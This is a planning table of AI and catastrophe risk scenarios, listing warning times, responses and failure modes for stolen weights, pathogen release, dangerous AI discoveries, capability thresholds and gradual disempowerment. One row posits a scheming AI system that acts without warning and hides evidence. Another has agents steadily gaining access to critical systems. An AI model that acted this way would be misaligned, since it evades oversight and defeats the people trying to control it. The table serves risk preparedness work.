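| Trigger: someone steals a model's weights | Days to months before misuse | Warn likely targets and strengthen their defences | Nobody can recall the copies |
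| Trigger: someone releases an engineered pathogen | Days to weeks | Isolate cases and use stocks of protective equipment | Doctors recognise the outbreak too late |
| Trigger: an AI model makes a dangerous discovery | Weeks to months, if the discoverer keeps it secret | Restrict access and bring forward a prepared replacement | No replacement exists, or others find the same thing first |
| Trigger: a scheming system decides to act | Possibly none | Limit its access and keep independent backups before any sign appears | People wait for evidence that the system has reason to hide |
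| Mixed: a model approaches a capability threshold | Weeks to months | Add the promised safeguards or pause | The company moves the threshold |
| Drift: agents gain access to critical systems | Months to years | Let permissions expire unless operators justify them | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Drift: people lose the ability to work without AI | Years | Hold regular drills and keep trained staff | Each year's delay looks harmless |
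| Drift: governments depend less on their citizens | Years to decades | Protect political rights and sources of public influence early | Prosperity hides the change until voters have little power to reverse it |
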